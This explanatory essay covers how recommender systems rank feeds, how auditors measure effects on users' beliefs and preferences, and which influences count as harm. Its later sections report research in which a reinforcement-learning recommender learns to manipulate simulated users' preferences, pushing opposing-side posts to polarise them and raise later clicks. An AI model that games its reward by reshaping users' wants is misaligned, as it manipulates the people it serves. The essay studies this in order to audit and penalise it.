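# How recommender systems affect users' beliefs and preferences, and the case for auditing them

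## How recommender systems work and what an audit of their effects measures

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond to them. These systems pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the products on an Amazon page and the songs in a Spotify playlist. Platforms hold far more material than anyone can look at, so some selection is unavoidable. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's figure that users missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before the company began to rank them. Whether a system's selections also change what people believe and want is harder to determine, and the answer depends on knowing what the system does with a user's data.

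### How a feed is built

Most large platforms build a feed in roughly the same steps, and X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for outsiders to trace them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the version released in September 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest are strangers' posts that match the user's apparent interests. The software drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as a like, a reply or a share. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by the total.

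The software then makes a few corrections. Under the code's default settings, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, and also by 0.75 if the post is a reply. A reply from an account the user does not follow therefore keeps 0.5625 of its original score. Finally, the software mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

The predictions are based mostly on past behaviour. Narayanan explains that recommender systems usually look at how similar users responded to similar posts, counting two users as similar if they have engaged with many of the same things. This method doesn't require any information about a post's subject. The predictions are rather poor for any one person. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. But across millions of users, even weak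 predictions are good at identifying the posts that will spread.

A post's score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response and each w is the weight on that response. Changing the weights can change which post scores higher. Suppose post A has a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01, while post B, which is perhaps more annoying, has a like probability of 0.04 and a reply probability of 0.05. If the weight on a like is 1, post B scores higher than post A only when the weight on a reply is above 1.5.

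| Weight on a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.115 | 0.04 + 0.075 = 0.115 | tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | B |

The rows have the same posts, user and predictions, and differ only in the weight, which a person at the company chose.

Real weights have been at least this lopsided. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, according to Narayanan, and the company cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. At Twitter in 2023, a reply reportedly counted 27 times as much as a like. Weights can also be negative. X (2026) lists blocking, muting and reporting among the 15 responses its rewritten system predicts, and these lower a post's score. If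 post B also had a 0.01 chance of being reported, and a report had a weight of −50, B's score would fall from 0.54 to 0.04 and A would rank first again.

Outsiders do not know what weights X now uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of zero because X sets the working values elsewhere. Outsiders can learn from the code which responses the system predicts, but not which of them it rewards.

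### The feedback loop

Recommendations in a feed shape users' behaviour, and the system uses the resulting clicks to predict what to recommend next. This process is called a feedback loop.

Suppose a user likes cooking videos and travel videos equally, and clicks on half of whichever she sees. If her feed has ten of each, she clicks on five of each. One day the feed happens to have sixteen cooking videos and four travel videos, so she clicks on eight cooking videos and two travel videos. A system that only counts clicks will infer that she prefers cooking four to one, and will show her even less travel the next day.

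A better system would divide the clicks by the number of videos shown. Engineers do attempt such corrections, for example by adjusting for the extra attention people pay to items at the top. But the correction is never complete, because the platform only observes choices that its earlier recommendations influenced. This makes it difficult to tell which clicks come from a user's real preferences and which from the recommendations, a problem that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Simulations of this feedback loop have produced different results. The simulated users of Chaney and colleagues grew more alike. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), users bought more varied things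 individually but less varied things as a group. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found a setting in which feedback seemed to make users less alike.

### Exposure, behaviour, beliefs and preferences

An audit of influence can measure four things: what the system showed a user (exposure), what the user did in response (behaviour), what the user thinks is true (beliefs), and what the user wants (preferences).

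In the cooking example, cooking videos went from 50 per cent of the user's feed to 80 per cent, and their share of her clicks rose by the same amount. Her preference did not change, because she still clicked on half of each kind. An auditor who saw only the feed, or only the click totals, might well report that the system had made her more interested in cooking. To find out, the auditor would have to show her ten of each kind again. If she now clicked on seven cooking videos and three travel videos, that would be some evidence of a preference shift, a change in what she wants that the recommendations caused. One such test would not settle it, since she might have clicked on more cooking videos because she was hungry.

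An audit has to measure beliefs separately from preferences, usually with a survey. A user could watch four travel videos and become convinced that a certain city is dangerous, but still like travel videos as much as before.

Preferences are the most awkward of the four to measure because there are two ways to do it. A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what a system infers from their behaviour. Platforms rely on revealed preferences because behaviour produces more data. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more of them. Stated and revealed preferences can conflict. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video. The platform logs the angry video as a success,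 even though the user later regrets watching it.

Filter bubbles and rabbit holes are both patterns of exposure, so someone could be in either without changing their mind about anything. In a filter bubble, personalisation mostly shows people what fits their existing views. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that becomes steadily narrower or more extreme. Exposure is also an unreliable guide to the direction of an effect. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) cites research suggesting that contact with opposing views, rather than the lack of it, may polarise people. It also distinguishes filter bubbles, which the algorithm creates, from echo chambers, which arise because people seek out the like-minded. To attribute an effect to the algorithm, an auditor has to exclude the influence of users' own choices.

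### Comparisons, random assignment and the size of effects

Isolating a recommender's effect requires a comparison. Suppose 60 per cent of the political posts in a user's feed agree with her views. A chronological feed of posts from the accounts she follows might be at 70 per cent, in which case the ranking has reduced the agreement. A random sample of posts from the whole platform might be at 45 per cent, in which case her follows and the ranking together have increased it. If the system had held a different record of her past clicks, the figure might have been 50 per cent. All of these can be true of the same feed at once, so a claim that an algorithm "amplifies" something is incomplete without saying what the feed is being compared with.

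None of the alternatives is neutral. A chronological feed is also an algorithm, as Narayanan points out, and it too favours accounts that already have a wide reach. It also depends on which accounts the user follows, and an earlier recommendation may have suggested some of them. Showing random items removes both influences. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) calls a platform that does this "open loop", but few people would use one for long. The same user with different data is in many ways the cleanest comparison. It is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had one thing been different. But a real person has only one history, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that audits with real users cannot construct alternative ones. This is a large part of why auditors use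 automated accounts, which are scripted to imitate users and are identical except in the one respect under test.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), by Duskin and colleagues, describes an audit in which automated Twitter accounts built their networks either with or without the platform's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. Without those accounts for comparison, an auditor could have found like-minded clusters among the accounts that used the recommender and blamed the recommender for them.

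Automated accounts have no beliefs or tastes, so measuring effects on these requires studying people, and people choose their own settings. Users who switch to a chronological feed may be more interested in politics, or more irritated by it, than users who keep the default, so the feed may not be the reason if the two groups' opinions differ a month later. Random assignment removes this self-selection. When a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the groups are alike on average beforehand, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, and researchers can attribute a later difference to the assignment if it is larger than chance would produce. Some participants will switch back, but researchers normally still compare the groups as assigned, because leaving out the switchers would bring self-selection back in. The result is the intention-to-treat effect, which usually understates the feed's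 effect on people who stay with it.

Platforms constantly run randomised tests, called A/B tests, mostly to see whether a change keeps people opening the app. Experiments by platforms offer the strongest evidence of cause, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, but published ones are rare and happen at the company's discretion. Short tests can also mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A more basic problem, Narayanan explains, is that an experiment assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. If a feed damages public debate, the control group is affected too, so the difference between the groups may be close to zero.

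Studies mostly report results in percentage points or standard deviations. If 20 per cent of one group and 23 per cent of the other share a political post in a given week, the difference is 3 percentage points. It is also a 15 per cent increase, which sounds larger. Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If people rate a political party from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

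A finding of "no significant effect" needs the same care. An estimate of 0.02 standard deviations with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10 is consistent with no effect, but equally consistent with an effect of 0.04. Even the effect of 0.1 from the last example, at the edge of the interval, is unlikely but not ruled out.

### What an audit is and who conducts one

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated question or standard. Researchers use the word more narrowly. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour. Regulators tend to mean a check on whether a company has met its obligations, which can be a very different exercise. Meßmer and Degeling expected that auditors checking compliance would mainly establish whether a platform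 had carried out a risk assessment, not whether the assessment was any good.

A platform's own staff can conduct an audit. They have the best access to data but the least independence. The platform can also pay an outside firm to do it, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms every year, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes. Regulators can investigate for themselves, and so can outsiders with no contract with the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) includes academics, journalists, civil society groups and users in this last group.

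Outsiders can usually see only a recommender system's outputs. Bekavac and Mayer observe that tests of these outputs can show how a recommender behaves but not why. Reading the code should help, but few people have been able to do so. A 2025 review of 176 audit studies found only one that inspected source code, and it did not concern a recommender system. When Bekavac and Mayer read X's code, they found 13 places where the working software depends on a model, list or setting that X did not publish.

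Meßmer and Degeling divide an audit into the steps of planning, defining scenarios, measuring and evaluating. Defining scenarios does the most to make the audit possible, because a concern such as "harm to mental well-being" is too vague to test. A scenario specifies a person (a young adult in a crisis), a part of the platform (the recommended timeline), a harm (heavy exposure to posts about self-harm) and a further consequence (more such crises among young adults). Auditors can measure the exposure on the platform, but measuring the consequence requires a study of people.

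To audit a recommender's influence on beliefs and preferences, an auditor first decides which influences would count as harm and works out how the recommender could produce them. The auditor then records what the recommender shows to automated accounts and real users, and compares the real users' feeds with what they say they want. Experiments can test whether this exposure changes political attitudes, tastes or purchases. The auditor separately measures how far users can alter their own recommendations, because a user who can easily leave a bad feed is in a different position from one who cannot. An audit required by law can then be judged by which of these things it measured and what it compared them with.

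## Deciding which influences on users count as harm

An auditor who finds that a feed has changed what a user wants still has to decide whether the change is harmful. More data will not settle this, and what the auditor counts as harm affects which data to collect. An auditor worried about hidden influence will check whether users know why they are seeing a post, while one worried about overuse will ask users whether they regret the time they spent on the feed.

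### Six areas of concern

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) reviewed the literature in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* and sorted the problems into six areas. Inappropriate content is material that conflicts with a user's values or with cultural norms. Privacy covers data leaks and inferences, since a system can use data on similar people to build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has shared very little. Autonomy and personal identity covers recommendations that push users in a direction, try to hook them or narrow their options, as well as sorting people into categories they would not recognise, such as "bought a novelty sweater". Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why an item appeared. Fairness concerns recommendations that reproduce social biases. The sixth area, wider social effects, includes filter bubbles and propaganda.

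Milano and colleagues also separate losses of utility (roughly, how well off someone is) from violations of rights, and immediate harms from exposure to risk. A negligent doctor wrongs a patient even if the patient recovers. Similarly, a platform that stores sensitive data carelessly wrongs its users before anyone steals the data, so an auditor cannot clear it just because no user has suffered yet.

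Most of the work they reviewed evaluates recommenders only from the perspective of the people who receive the recommendations. But recommenders also affect the interests of others, such as musicians whose songs never appear in anyone's playlist, and of the public.

### Three kinds of bias

People who call a recommender biased may mean different things. Political skew is a difference in the reach a system gives to parties or viewpoints. If one party's posts make up 50 per cent of the political posts in users' chronological feeds and 60 per cent in their ranked feeds, the ranking has skewed the feeds towards that party by 10 percentage points. Demographic disparity is a difference between groups of people in what the system shows them or how well it serves them. A job site might show an engineering vacancy to 30 per cent of its qualified men but 20 per cent of its equally qualified women. Popularity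 bias gives already popular items more exposure than users' interest in them justifies. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites work by Fleder and Hosanagar showing that recommendations based on similar users' behaviour can create "artificial blockbusters".

One bias can cause another. If one party's politicians are more famous, popularity bias will produce a political skew even if nobody at the company has a political aim.

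Demographic disparities often start in the data. Milano and colleagues describe two sources: population imbalance, where the data reflect existing social patterns, and observation bias, which comes from the feedback loop. If the job site rarely shows engineering vacancies to women, few women will apply, and the system will infer that women are not interested. This can happen even if the system has no record of users' sex or race. In 2018 Black users of Netflix reported that the films it suggested seemed to match their race. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, explains this as an unintended by-product of predicting engagement. Elahi (2021) also separates unwanted effects of the algorithm from those of the data. A disparity is not automatically unfair. Few would object, for example, to a music service that plays more Spanish songs to Spanish speakers.

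### Hidden influence

Autonomy is the hardest of the six areas to design a test for, because there are several accounts of how a recommender could damage it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) bases its account on manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion and coercion are open, as is a nutrition label, since people who hear an argument or a threat know that someone is trying to influence them. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, although the benefit might justify it.

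Susser and colleagues consider people autonomous when they can think their choices through and, on reflection, endorse their reasons as their own. Manipulation interferes with both abilities. It harms the process of deciding, so the harm remains even when the manipulator steers people towards something good for them.

Requiring intention makes it hard to establish that a recommender has manipulated anyone. A system that ranks by predicted viewing time may show diet videos to insecure teenagers even though nobody decided to exploit their insecurity. Under a strict definition this is not manipulation, and an auditor would need the company's internal documents to show that someone intended it. Such documents sometimes surface. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on Facebook strategy papers about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", though Facebook said it had never used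 this to target adverts.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that manipulation does not always take away people's autonomy. They imagine Cordula, whose self-improvement app prompts her to question every habit and convention. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and endorses these changes on reflection, so she seems both autonomous and manipulated. The example is not entirely convincing, because the app does not hide its influence and Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her. Either way, an auditor who shows that an influence was hidden still has to test whether users lost any ability to decide for themselves.

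An auditor can usefully compare users who know about an influence with users who don't. *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024) simulated a book recommender that favoured certain titles. The simulated readers' preferences moved by 9.79 per cent when the system concealed the favouring, 4.01 per cent when it disclosed it, and 2.58 per cent when it favoured nothing. These figures aren't evidence about people, because simulated readers respond as they are programmed to, but an auditor could run the same comparison with real users.

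### Conflict with what users want to want

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the latter a second-order desire. Brown argues that people are being themselves when they act on desires they endorse. A recommender can make people more likely to act on desires they don't endorse, even if none of its influence is hidden.

Brown thinks current recommenders do so by design, because they learn from behaviour, and a twelve-second stop at a video looks the same whether the user enjoyed it or turned away to talk to a spouse. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them for weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People rarely restrict something they are content with, but phone use has many causes besides recommendations.

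*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. The platform in the model is well-meaning but can only observe how long users stay. It is like a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self, system 1, and a self that thinks ahead, system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Until it has had enough, it gains an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of what the user could otherwise be doing. System 1 wants one more item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, and whenever it does, the user continues automatically.

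A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The user then keeps going until system 1 loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items. These bring system 2 no value and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives:

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

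If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |
| More lasting interest, not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

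Two of the rows have visits of ten items, but the user gains 10 from one and nothing from the other. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will climb until users abruptly quit. More accurate predictions of behaviour would not help, and *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) warns that focusing on predicting behaviour well can hide such failures.

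Moreish content isn't always bad for users. If v rises to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, visits lengthen from 5 items to 6, and the benefit also rises from 5 to 6.

The model shows that people can use a platform heavily and get no satisfaction from it, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the ones that count. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. It adds that a weak wish to want something else should not automatically override a strong want.

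### Failure of self-understanding

Brown's other condition for being oneself is self-understanding. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim called Farah notices that her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and she limits contact with her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts because of the London neighbourhood she lives in. The harm came from her false conclusion about herself, even though nobody exploited a weakness of hers and she acted on desires she endorses. An explanation of the recommendations could have prevented that mistake.

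### Three cases: jazz, diet videos and a voter's priorities

Suppose a listener who never cared for jazz hears a few jazz tracks in her automatic playlists, and a year later jazz is half of what she plays. She is glad to have become someone who likes jazz, so her desires don't conflict. She also understands herself well enough, as long as she doesn't take the playlists as proof that she always loved jazz. Whether she was harmed is less clear on the hidden-influence account. If the service favoured those tracks because it pays lower royalties on them, it influenced her intentionally and covertly. But it is hard to identify a weakness that it exploited, unless her letting a playlist run counts as one.

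The second user searches for a low-calorie recipe, and within a month her feed is full of weight-loss videos, which she watches late at night and wishes she didn't. Her urge to watch them conflicts with what she wants to want. Whether this is also manipulation depends on whether anyone at the company meant to reach her when she felt low. She may also make Farah's mistake, with worse consequences, by taking the videos as a sign that she needs to lose weight when they appeared because other women her age watch them. Suppose that after six months she embraces the diet wholeheartedly. The objection based on conflicting desires no longer applies, even though she may be ill. To object at this point, an auditor needs a standard of health that doesn't depend on her approval.

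The voter used to rank health care as the most important issue. After three months of seeing more posts about crime, she ranks crime first. Every post was accurate, she has not changed her mind about any policy, and she stands by her new ranking. Unlike a persuader, the feed gave her no reasons to put crime first and only brought the subject up more often. She can't easily detect this influence, but Susser and colleagues' definition again requires someone to have intended it. Her self-understanding is more clearly at risk, because she believes she is just keeping up with the news. She is right about that if crime in her city has risen, so an auditor would have to check her feed against crime figures before objecting. Even then, the main harm might be to the public, if many other voters shifted in the same way.

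### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of preference

The dieter and the voter both approve of the change once it has happened. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why such approval is weak evidence, using the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one has a value of −100 to him, but it converts him, and each later one is worth 100. Over three rounds the total is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

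Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it would also hold people to whatever they wanted at the start, even if Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist. It might also have kept the listener from discovering jazz. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each rule either risks undesirable influence or is so restrictive that following it often means doing nothing. The influence on Bob can seem welcome if the same numbers are paired with a different story, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is legitimate.

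How a change came about can help show whether it was harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they want from people whose values themselves change without leaving them better informed. Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that learning is usually acceptable to them but induced addiction is not. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) would require people to endorse the change in retrospect, and would also set other conditions, such as limits on manipulation and on conflict between short-term wants and longer-term values.

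An auditor could combine these ideas by asking whether the user would have agreed beforehand to this kind of influence, whether she approves of the result, and whether she still approves after learning how it happened. The jazz listener would probably say yes to all three questions, while Bob would have said no to the first.

### Objections to judging influence at all

Parents, friends and radio stations also shape tastes, so singling out recommenders may seem arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran agree that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Susser and colleagues reply that people can usually notice ordinary influences and take them into account, as when they discount a friend's enthusiasm for a band. But people also absorb much in childhood without noticing, so this is only partly right. The argument still gives an auditor a reason to object to particular methods of influence,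 though not to influence itself.

The related objection that no neutral feed exists to serve as a standard doesn't rule out an audit, because an audit needs only a comparison. A doctor can establish which of two diets raises blood pressure more without knowing what a neutral diet would be. Similarly, an auditor can compare the effects of two feeds even if, as Milano and colleagues accept, every recommendation is a nudge and every nudge embeds values. But the auditor should name the comparison before seeing the data.

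The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other content. An auditor who counts her narrow feed as a harm is overriding her taste. Governments could also abuse such judgements, and Milano and colleagues warn that an "ethical filter" might limit citizens' access to politically sensitive content.

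The usual reply is to judge a feed by its users' own standards, for example by whether the dog lover could get other videos if she tried. This works for her but less well for the dieter, whose standards the feed may have changed, and it leaves out harm to other people. Milano and colleagues also object that making users responsible for their own protection gives them work that many cannot do. Any audit will therefore reflect some of the auditor's values, and the best an auditor can do is state them so that readers who disagree can discount the findings.

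Recommenders can also help people discover what they care about. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House did not defer, because the recommendations led her to ask a question that she then answered herself. If she had controlled her feeds completely, she might never have come across that playlist. An audit would misjudge her case if it counted every change in users as harm, or all extra control as a benefit.

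### Turning concerns into tests

To test for any of these harms, an auditor has to choose what to observe, what to compare it with, and what result would count as evidence of harm. The table gives one possible test for each.

| Concern | What to observe | Comparison | Result that counts against the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate content | Share of weight-loss videos in young users' feeds | The same users' feeds before they marked such videos as unwanted | The share does not fall |
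| Privacy | How accurately an outsider can guess sensitive traits from a user's recommendations | Guesses without the recommendations | Clearly better guesses with them |
| Hidden influence | Users' choices of items that the platform favours | Users who know about the favouring | A much larger effect when the platform conceals it |
| Conflict with what users want to want | Time spent, and whether users later call it well spent | The same users with a less moreish feed | More time but less satisfaction |
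| Failure of self-understanding | Users' own explanations of why they see certain posts | The factors that produced the recommendations | Many users draw false conclusions about themselves |
| Opacity | How well users predict what a change of settings will do | Users who receive no explanations | Explanations bring no improvement |
| Political skew | Each party's share of political posts | The same users' chronological feeds | A consistent gain for one party |
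| Demographic disparity | Share of qualified women who see a vacancy | Equally qualified men | A gap that differences in interest do not explain |
| Popularity bias | Share of recommendations that go to the top 1 per cent of items | Those items' share of choices when the order is random | A larger share of recommendations than of choices |
| Wider social effects | Issues that voters rank as most important | Voters randomly assigned to a different feed | Priorities move towards whatever the feed showed more often |

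## Predicting how a recommender could change its users

To test whether a recommender changes what people want, an auditor needs some idea of how it could do so. A system that earns more by changing its users would produce different patterns in the data from one that follows their existing tastes too closely. Auditors can use formal models to predict those patterns before collecting data.

### A model in which recommendations move preferences

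Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, with one number for each feature an item might have. An item xₜ has a list of the same length, and the engagement it produces is

rₜ = uₜ · xₜ

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the features are cooking and politics, a user with preferences (0.5, 0.2) gives 0.5 to a pure cooking video, (1, 0), and 0.2 to a pure politics video, (0, 1).

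In this model, the next value of u depends on its present value and on the items the system has just shown. The system's reward is total engagement, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, which has no term that rewards or penalizes changes in u. A system could therefore completely change a user's preferences and still score well if the user stayed engaged.

A real recommender cannot observe u. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The platform's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The model therefore has to include users' preferences as well as their clicks. In such a model, a recommendation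 can raise the reward either by getting a click directly or by changing the user's preferences, which affects how she responds to later items.

Suppose a system will show a user three items. She clicks on ordinary items with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first provocative item with probability 0.4, but seeing it makes her like such items more, so she clicks on each later one with probability 0.8.

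| Items shown | First | Second | Third | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three provocative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A short-sighted system compares 0.5 clicks with 0.4 and shows the ordinary item. It faces the same comparison at the next two steps, so it never reaches the 0.8. A system that plans ahead compares the three-step totals, 1.5 and 2.0, and shows the provocative item, giving up 0.1 clicks now for 0.6 later.

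Designers can set how much future rewards count with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay, so the provocative course is worth 0.4 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² and the ordinary one 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ². The provocative course is worth more once γ exceeds about 0.26, so in this example even a small weight on future rewards is enough to favor it. Recommenders that plan ahead usually use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

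### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He claimed that algorithms maximise clicks by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. In his account, people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithms have pushed users towards the extremes, with consequences that include the resurgence of fascism.

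A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose tastes are more predictable. Suppose a user clicks on half of the left-wing articles she sees and half of the right-wing ones. The system gets an average of 0.5 clicks per article whichever side it shows her. If her click probabilities move to 0.9 for one side and 0.1 for the other, her average interest in politics is the same as before, but the system can now get 0.9 clicks per article by showing her only the side she prefers. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform may have more material for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones.

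zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post that quotes Russell's passage, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that existing ones do. Making someone slightly more predictable brings a small and delayed gain, which random variation in clicks would probably hide. Showing her what she already likes brings a much larger one. The post also separates preferences from information: someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch a lot of it without wanting anything she didn't want before.

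A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. If the first provocative item in the three-step example had a click probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the short-sighted system would show it too, and the user would change just as much. Evidence that a feed made people more extreme would therefore not confirm Russell's claim. The commenter suggests testing this by giving an algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click on and one they are less likely to click on but that polarises those who do. If the algorithm repeatedly chose the second item after it had stopped experimenting, its choice would be hard to explain without Russell's mechanism.

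### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans formalized this idea as user tampering. User tampering is learnable if the system can change a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. An auditor could apply this definition directly in a simulator by training the system once with users whose preferences can change and once with users whose preferences stay fixed, then comparing the recommendations. This requires a simulator because an auditor can't hold real people's preferences fixed.

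They tested whether a system would learn to tamper by training it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five kinds of user, the moderate left-winger, began with click probabilities of 0.3 for the left-wing source, 0.25 for the centrist one and 0.1 for the right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

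With left-wing users, the trained system tried out left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist posts, since nothing it showed could change that user's preferences. The same pattern appeared with four users who had played no part in the training.

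Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, based on research in which contact with opposing views increased polarisation. The simulation therefore shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform. They also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it performed about as well. They consider this a reason for more concern, because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy although a harmless one did nearly as well. But the small difference also suggests that a platform could avoid tampering with little loss in performance, and that a real system might never detect the harmful strategy's advantage.

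### Estimating a shift before release and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms predict preference shifts before they release a new recommender. Their method has five steps.

1. The platform collects logs of what its past recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
2. It trains a model on the logs to estimate each user's preferences at every step. Because nobody can observe preferences, the method assumes a rule that links them to choices: the better an item matches a user's preferences, the more likely she is to choose it. Training then favours estimates that make her actual choices likely.
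3. It simulates the new recommender. The recommender offers a set of items, the model predicts a choice, the choice joins the user's history, and the model estimates her preferences again. Many repetitions give a range of possible futures.
4. It compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers have some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the user received random items.
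5. It adds the comparison to the system's reward and trains the system again.

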